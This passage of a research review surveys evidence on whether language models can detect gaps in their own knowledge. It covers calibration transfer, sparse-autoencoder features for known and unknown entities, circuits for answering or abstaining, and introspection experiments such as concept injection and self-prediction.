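| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained score was better than guessing on every task, so the model had learned something general. But the score's values were often badly wrong. On LAMBADA, nearly all of them were low, and the Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on more tasks improved the ranking on GSM8K but turned the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

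EpiCaR shows the same split between ranking and calibration. Training Qwen3 8B with it on MATH raised the model's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.654 to 0.722, but also raised its ECE from 0.215 to 0.364. The model got 89.5% of the problems right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.105 of that error, and most of it must be underconfidence. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, EpiCaR barely changed the original models' AUROC.

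Kapoor and colleagues found better transfer, but across smaller changes. Their estimator worked about as well on social science as on other subjects, even though its training set contained almost no social science. It also transferred from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, while the small network reading fixed hidden states did not transfer well in that direction. Ghasemabadi and Niu report that Gnosis transfers better between models of different sizes than between models that write out long reasoning and models that answer directly.

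### Knowledge of one's own competence, or of which questions are hard?

To check whether their estimator was only recognising hard questions, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training data with different, incorrect answers but kept the original labels. The estimator could then learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as the small network trained on fixed hidden states with the real answers, but clearly worse than the full method. So the full method's estimates depend on the answer as well as the question.

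Judging an answer doesn't require self-knowledge, though. Classifiers trained on general-purpose text embeddings, which contain nothing from inside the model being judged, also matched the small network. Mistral 7B learned to predict Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the estimates are probably not specific to the model. Similarly, a Gnosis predictor trained on Qwen3 1.7B judged the mathematics answers of a related 4-billion-weight model with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for that model's own predictor.

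Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's predicted probability that it can answer a question, reflects what that particular model knows or only how hard the question is. They trained P(IK) for two models of the same size that had learned from different text, then examined the trivia questions that only one model got right. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have had a higher average P(IK) on the same set of questions. Model A averaged 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only B got right, while model B averaged 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. The difference is real but small, and it doesn't require introspection. Each P(IK) was trained on a record of its own model's successes, and an outside predictor trained on the same record could also learn that model's strengths.

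Invented facts allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter decides what the model has learned. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B on some made-up biographies and left others out. All the biographies had the same structure, so the included ones weren't about easier topics. A predictor given only the hidden state at the end of a question then classified the requested information as coming from included biographies, excluded ones or a mixture. It was right 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It was least accurate on mixtures, which it classified correctly about half the time.

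A second predictor classified the model's responses as reliable, questionable or lacking any basis in the training data. Using hidden states, it had an average F1 of about 0.74 across the three classes, compared with 0.53 for a version that used only text features. This is decent evidence that hidden states can carry information about what a particular model has learned, beyond the apparent difficulty of the question, though it comes from one very small model. Suslov also gave the predictors the model's weights, which improved the classification of responses only slightly and unevenly and didn't improve the overall F1 for identifying which biographies the model had seen.

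## Internal signals for known and unknown facts in language models

Suslov could tell from a single hidden state whether a small model had learned a made-up biography. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information, for example when it declines to answer a question. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden state and checking whether the model behaves differently.

### Features for known and unknown entities

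Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, ran this kind of experiment with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs, using facts recorded in Wikidata, a public database. They mainly tested Google's Gemma 2 language models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

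To look inside the models they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a hidden state x as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + b

Each d is a direction from a large dictionary, each a is the activation of that direction for this input, and b is a constant. Training keeps most activations at zero, so each hidden state uses only a few directions. Researchers call each direction a feature, and many features correspond to recognisable concepts.

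Ferrando and colleagues compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They kept the feature with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of entity, so that the result wouldn't be specific to, say, films. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

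### Turning the features up and down

Observing these activations doesn't show whether they track ignorance itself or something that accompanies it, such as an unusual spelling. Changing a feature tests whether later layers respond to it.

Ferrando and colleagues strengthened features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the hidden state, x + αd. They tested this on 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the model already declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

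The features came from the base model, before the chat training that teaches a model to decline. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusals to an existing signal.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so they may have put the model into states it never reaches on its own. Another experiment in the same paper avoided this problem by altering the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. This change sharply reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the direction contributes to ordinary refusals, although the control with random features covered only the additions.

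The features also affect recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts about an entity by attending to its name, and they attend less to unknown names. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, while raising the known-entity feature increased it. This makes the refusals harder to interpret. When a model declines a question about a famous player, the refusal might be accurate because the intervention has stopped the model from retrieving the answer.

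The features seem less closely linked to the model's explicit statements about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities. The features shifted its answer in the expected direction, but the known-entity feature had only a slight effect.

### A default that familiar names suppress

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked a question, features that lead it to decline are active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress these default features. Claude therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude fairly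 consistently replied that he plays chess.

This mechanism can produce false answers without any intervention, because a familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. This is good evidence about the cause of the error, because the model made the mistake by itself.

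The account is based on a few prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, whereas the corresponding intervention worked in Gemma. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Refusals that follow the date

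*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested whether refusals track ignorance across a wider range of questions. Some of the 784 questions were about obscure facts that probably appeared in the training data, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. Others were about events after the training data ended. The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B.

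| Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. All its refusals were to questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. A probe on the hidden state distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers better than the best text-based prediction did, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, so the mention of a year doesn't fully explain the refusals. For Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

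Kazei then pushed Qwen's hidden state towards refusal just before the first token of the answer. Most wrong answers then began like refusals, but only about a third became full refusals, and the rest went on to answer the question. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden state produced full refusals at the same rate, so on Qwen the push seems to do little more than change how the reply begins. On Gemma, 87% of the openings became full refusals when the push was larger in magnitude than the hidden state, and 30% to 40% did when it was smaller. Ferrando and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so their counts could include replies that open with such a phrase and then answer the question.

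Pushing the other way turned most of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers and left its correct answers intact. So Qwen had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer, as it should. But this is a weak test of self-knowledge. Qwen was right on only 28% of the questions about recent events that it attempted, so a rule of declining questions with recent dates would also pass.

### The circuit for answering and abstaining

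Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions they should decline. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their unanswerable questions had no definite answer, or came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or lacked a document needed to work it out. Just before the first token of the reply, they measured

margin = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

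A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the full response 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.91, depending on the model and the dataset, but it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question and answered it.

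The final hidden state is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter by giving each one an adjustable gate and training the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate, and separately to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close are "commitment-promoting", and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open are "abstention-promoting". Together they make up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components. The commitment-promoting components tend to act in earlier layers. When a model does abstain, the margin typically turns negative only in the last fifth of its layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer because the abstention signal comes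 too late and is too weak.

Amplifying either group by up to three times changed the models' behaviour:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

These results confirm that the components influence whether a model answers. But each intervention reduced one kind of error while increasing the other by almost the same amount, much as moving a threshold would, so neither made the models better at identifying which questions to decline.

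Removing the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the reverse of what their name suggests. A likely reason is that the gates select components by how much their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a "commitment-promoting" component may mostly help to tell the two apart. Removing these components lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components.

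A small classifier trained on the circuit's separate contributions decided correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It did worse with random components, so the gain depends on which components it reads. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation. They distinguish four places to measure uncertainty: the updates from individual components, the hidden state those updates add up to, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. The model computes these in order, and each step can lose information. In one of their examples, a model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all agree on the same wrong result, while its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Their framework describes what an observer can recover and doesn't settle whether the model uses that information,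 so it neither confirms nor narrows the findings from interventions.

Nguyen and colleagues' results limit how widely Anthropic's account applies. In Claude, refusal is the default and familiarity suppresses it, while in these ten models the tendency to answer builds up first and abstention comes later as a correction. Kazei's results with Qwen also suggest that answering is the default. The difference may come from training, since Claude 3.5 Haiku also guesses when used without the chat format. For example, it completed a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport with "pickleball". The kinds of question also differ. Nguyen and colleagues don't study wrong answers to answerable questions, and a careful reader can often see that a passage lacks the answer without knowing anything about the model's memory.

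### Internal signals without words of doubt

An internal signal may have little effect on the text of a model that was never trained to decline to answer. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a model with 318 million weights entirely on classical Chinese. They gave it descriptions of real, invented and half-invented events. One half-invented description had the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination, which he did, and presenting the art of flying, which he did not. For each description they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

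Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for half-invented ones, with 92 descriptions of each kind. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned facts. The differences may also reflect unfamiliar wording. One phrase from the description of a real event appears 40 times in the training text, while a phrase about conquering the Arab Empire, from the description of an invented event, never appears.

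The model's words of doubt followed a different pattern, appearing in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of questions and 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones. In the classical texts, ministers often begin with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail, so the model probably learned the phrase as a courtesy. The difference has a p-value of 0.023, but it comes from seven non-independent snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it only suggestive.

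They also tested seven older English and Japanese models. Five had clearly higher perplexity on invented history, but none expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar questions. The tests of doubt were small, with only five questions of each kind in Japanese. The results support the view that a model needs specific training to put its uncertainty into words, at least up to 1.6 billion weights, the size of the largest model tested.

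### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar names?

The way Ferrando and colleagues selected their features can't distinguish knowledge of an entity from familiarity with its name. They discarded entities about which a model knew only a little, so a feature that tracked only familiarity would have scored just as well. The features also can't indicate that the model knows one fact about an entity and lacks another. These language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of a name can't depend on the words that follow. At "Jordan", for example, the features have the same activations in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" as in "Michael Jordan was born in the year".

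In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and factual knowledge separately in four Polish models. Brzezinka asked the models who or what something was, using famous names, obscure real names and invented ones. One simple measure was how concentrated a layer's activity is in a few neurons. It separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model, and it separated famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so the models weren't just reacting to made-up words.

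The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, recognised famous names almost perfectly but got most of the facts about them wrong. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and required all five to be correct. The smallest model met this standard for none, and the three larger models met it for 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient standard, the four models succeeded for 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes. Many wrong answers identified the right person but invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

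Separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model, but results varied so much between models and grading rules that Brzezinka considers this only suggestive. The models also almost never used the familiarity signal to refuse or hedge. Their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes included two refusals and one hedge.

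Signals read at the end of the question can depend on which fact it asks for. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature there, in an earlier 2-billion-weight Gemma chat model, that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Their test excluded refusals, so every error was a case where the model answered despite whatever the feature indicated. In ordinary text, the feature is active on statements about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This comes closer to a signal of missing knowledge, but it is far from reliable. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the hidden states of questions a model gets right and wrong overlap considerably.

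The interventions therefore give good evidence that some models use a signal of whether a name is familiar. Familiarity often coincides with whether they can answer correctly, because models tend to have learned little about names that rarely appear in their training data. There is much less evidence that models decline to answer because they detect that they lack a particular fact about a familiar name. The known-entity features push them towards answering even when that fact is missing.

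## Whether language models' reports about themselves show access to their own states

An internal feature for unknown names can make a model decline a question without the model reporting anything about itself. In other experiments, researchers ask models for such reports. A correct report is hard to interpret because a model can produce one without drawing on its internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to.

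### Privileged access and second-order computation

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The first, privileged access, requires the report to use information about the model's internal states that the input doesn't reveal. The second, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation of the model's own representations, with content such as "I produced this answer by guessing".

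A language model can correctly report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, without having privileged access to it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its temperature. In a follow-up, models told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and those told to write a factual one reported a low temperature. A different model could infer the temperature just as well by reading the same text.

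A report can also have privileged access without second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. The rule might be very reliable, and it depends on an internal state, but nothing in it represents that state as a state of the model. Reading a hidden state can't be enough for introspection, because every layer of a language model takes hidden states as input, even when the model is judging the sentiment of a film review.

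The second condition is demanding, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for it. Some philosophers also reject it because they think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on others. For a model that has to decide which questions to decline, privileged access matters more in practice, because a crude internal threshold that picked out the right questions would be as useful as a representation of ignorance.

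### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by comparing two models trained on the same facts about one of them. They gave one of the models prompts, such as the start of a sentence to complete, and recorded its replies. They then trained both models to answer the same questions about those replies, such as what the second character would be or whether a number would be even. Neither model could reason in writing before answering, and the test used kinds of prompt absent from the training.

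Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

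*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage could come from inherent differences between the two models. The objection is reasonable, because testing both directions rules out a difference in general ability but not a difference in how well each model can imitate the other. Binder and colleagues' second experiment is a better reply, because it compares one model's predictions with its own behaviour before and after further training. They trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 of Claude's replies, without any questions about its own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so it was not just repeating a memorised description.

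Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then report "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Simulation gives a model privileged access, but it needn't involve second-order computation, because the model extracts the character from an ordinary answer.

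Self-simulation is also of limited use for judging competence. A model can use it to predict what it would answer, and perhaps how probable that answer is, but not whether the answer is true. A model that has firmly learned a misconception would simulate the misconception. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o even in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", which doesn't depend on outside facts. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

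Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage without training the models to predict themselves. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting the first to tenth word of a reply
- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning at length
- working out which of five similar questions produced a given reply
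- guessing a secret word from clues written by another copy of the model

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' result, because the other models had no training on the behaviour they had to predict. The secret-word task also provides little evidence of introspection, since nearly every model scored above 90% and a model may succeed simply because it makes the same associations between words each time.

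On ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's prediction of its eventual choice was much closer to what it chose after reasoning than its immediate choice was. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But asking Qwen3 32B for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, and they suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis. If so, GPT-5.2 may have predicted its eventual choice by analysing the dilemma a little more, without representing anything about itself.

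### Injecting a concept into the hidden state

Lindsey changed a model's hidden states directly, so that detecting the change would require privileged access. To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", he recorded the model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected anything. In some trials, he added the vector while the model processed the question and wrote its reply. The prompt was the same with or without the vector.

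A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply that reported an injection and named the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, since otherwise the model could have noticed the concept in its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

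The controls rule out some simple explanations. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Lindsey also invited the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept without reporting an injection. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

Models usually failed, though. They did not report weak injections, and strong ones took over the reply. One model injected with "vegetables", for example, wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. He also stresses that injection creates a situation that models never encounter in ordinary use, and that the experiments don't directly demonstrate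 a second-order representation.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of the conversation, and the model then described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to draw on its earlier activations when it judges whether a reply was its own.

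### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predict labels made from their own hidden states. In one, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contained a false claim, such as that George Auriol, who worked in Paris, had worked in London. The researchers measured how strongly the model's hidden states encoded each city and sorted the measurements into three levels. The model then saw 30 examples and had to predict the level for new questions. Success was supposed to show that the model could monitor its own beliefs.

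Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the same levels from the input embeddings of two names, in this example "George Auriol" and "London". An input embedding is the fixed vector that a model looks up for a token before its first layer, so it contains no information about how the model processed the question. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Model | Answer whose strength is predicted | Model's own prediction | Classifier on input embeddings |
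|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Stored fact | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | False claim | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stored fact | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | False claim | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The figures show that a model could have succeeded without access to its hidden states, perhaps by recognising which names are common. They don't show that the classifiers are better learners than the models, because the classifiers learned from 450 questions and the models from 30 examples.

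In a second experiment of this kind, the labels came from a probe that separated morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Llama 3.1 8B predicted these labels well. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its output was unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. This undermines the original result, but it isn't strong evidence that models can't introspect. A random direction in the hidden state may correspond to nothing the model uses, and people can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons either.

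Aoki and colleagues used similar reasoning to test whether models can control their hidden states. They had a model repeat one sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score, without telling it that the score came from a probe on its hidden state. Because the text stayed fixed, the model couldn't raise the score by writing something more cheerful. In the sentiment test, the probe's output rose whether the score rewarded positive states, negative states or nothing. Across four models and three datasets, the effects of the feedback were small and inconsistent.

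### Detecting an injection or noticing something odd

Lindsey's experiment passes the input-only test by design. Singh and colleagues object that every injected trial was also unusual, so a general sensitivity to anything odd would produce the same reports. They added trials in which, without changing the activations, they put text in the prompt insisting that the model was obsessed with a concept.

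When Gemma 3 27B could report only an injected thought or nothing, it never reported an injection on normal trials. It reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of trials where only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues then added prompt manipulation as a third option. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers, as percentages, under one wording of the question.

| What the researchers changed | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
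|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Activations | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Llama reported that something was wrong in most trials with changed activations, but it attributed the problem to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Its answers still gave some information, since it reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a change to the prompt. With the other wording, it performed near chance.

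These results support the objection for the models that Singh and colleagues tested, which did not include Lindsey's Claude models. The errors on changed prompts are harder to interpret. The changes were visible in the prompt, so a careful reader could have classified those trials correctly without introspection, and the errors may reflect poor reading of the input.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect injections only as something unusual, then guess which concept was injected. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that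 concept.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote the injected word into the model's side of the conversation beforehand. This improved identification more than detection, which suggests that the two rely on different mechanisms. The models never reported an injection on trials without one, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

Injection also made Qwen more willing to agree with strange claims. At one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either claim there, so agreeableness doesn't explain all of those reports. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

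Asking a model to locate an injection avoids the problem of yes-or-no answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, changed its activations on one of them and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. But a linear probe on its hidden state was right 99.1% of the time, and a probe on the same network before any training was right 37.2% of the time. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read even in an untrained network. A model can therefore report the injection's location without a general ability to inspect its own processing, and there is no reason to expect a missing fact to leave such an obvious trace.

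### Tests that ask for a decision

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can skip a difficult trial. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the team's correct answers. A model with access to its own confidence should pass its teammate the questions it would get wrong.

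Ackerman measured this with partial correlations between each model's decisions and its earlier performance on the same questions, controlling for visible cues such as topic and length. For some models, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the decisions' partial correlation with whether the model had answered correctly was at most 0.3. Their correlation with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5, so the decisions were more closely related to the models' uncertainty than to their errors.

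The models made poor use of whatever signal they had. Visible cues often influenced delegation as much as confidence did, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher by delegating than either it or its teammate would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

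In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model must work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than when he told them only that the earlier answer had been lost, but even the best achieved only about half the possible increase. In his tests, neither random guessing, choosing implausible options nor adding noise could explain the increase for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini on either set of multiple-choice questions.

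These games have the advantage of not depending on a model's descriptions of itself. But removing the effect of a few visible cues is a weaker control than comparing the model with a second one, as Binder and colleagues did. A different model's uncertainty about the same questions might predict the decisions nearly as well as the model's own uncertainty does, because models tend to find the same questions hard.

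### Whose hidden states predict a model's errors?

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison for correctness, using probes instead of decisions. They trained one probe to predict a model's errors from that model's hidden state at the end of the question, and others to predict the same errors from the hidden states of different models reading the same question. If a model has privileged access to its own competence, the first probe should do better.

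On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own states generally didn't predict the model's correctness better than the best probe on another model's states. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models obscured a difference. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a signal that Gemma will fail is usually also a signal that Llama will. The researchers therefore tested the same probes on only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own states minus that of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers.

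| Model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On factual questions where the models disagreed, the probe on each model's own states did slightly better than the best other probe, closing roughly 5% of the gap to a perfect score. It had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the earliest layers and grew towards the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it comes from each model retrieving what it has memorised, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect.

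The advantage is statistically significant on most of the factual comparisons, but it is less impressive than the phrase "privileged knowledge" suggests. The reported percentages imply that the probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these factual disagreements, close to guessing. Selecting questions where the models disagree also lowers the other probes' scores. If Gemma's hidden state indicates that Gemma will succeed, a probe that has learned to predict Llama's success from that signal will be wrong on these questions. This effect accounts for part of the measured advantage, but it still requires Gemma's states to contain something specific to Gemma, so the conclusion holds.

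The result fits Suslov's experiment with invented biographies, where the hidden state also held information about what one particular model had learned. Neither experiment shows that the models use this information when they report on themselves.

### Applying the controls to a gradient detector

Gradient detectors such as GRADE and Grad Detect need the same comparisons. An experimenter would first train a classifier on the questions' input embeddings, using the same labelled examples, to see how much of the detector's success comes from recognising difficult questions. The experimenter would then compute the gradient features in a different model. To predict Llama's errors from Gemma's gradients, for example, they would give Gemma the same question and, for detectors that use the answer, Llama's answer as the stand-in label. If Gemma's gradients worked as well as Llama's, even on questions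 that only one of the models got right, the detector would not be using information specific to Llama. GRADE's scores on mathematics may well stay high with another model's gradients, since other models' hidden states predict mathematical errors so well.

A version of Binder and colleagues' changed-behaviour test would add stronger evidence. The experimenter could teach Llama a fact it didn't know, leave the question unchanged, and check whether the detector now predicts success. A detector that responds only to the wording would give the same prediction as before. Singh and colleagues' changed prompts suggest a second check, making a question look strange without making it harder for the model. A change in the detector's prediction would then suggest that it responds to oddity rather than to gaps in the model's knowledge.

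Passing all these tests would show that gradients give an outside observer information specific to one model. The model still wouldn't have access to that information. A loss gradient exists only after an outside program runs a backward pass, which stores the derivatives in memory that no layer reads. To produce its next token, the model can use the earlier tokens and their stored activations, but not these derivatives.

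A model also can't read its token probabilities directly while it computes them, and Ackerman suggests that it may instead have access to an earlier signal that correlates with them. A model could likewise have access to a signal that correlates with its gradients. To show that a model uses such a signal, an experimenter would have to alter the signal, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the unknown-entity feature.

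An engineer could also write the gradient score into the prompt. The model might then decide better when to decline to answer, but the score would be part of the input, and any other model given the same prompt could use it too.
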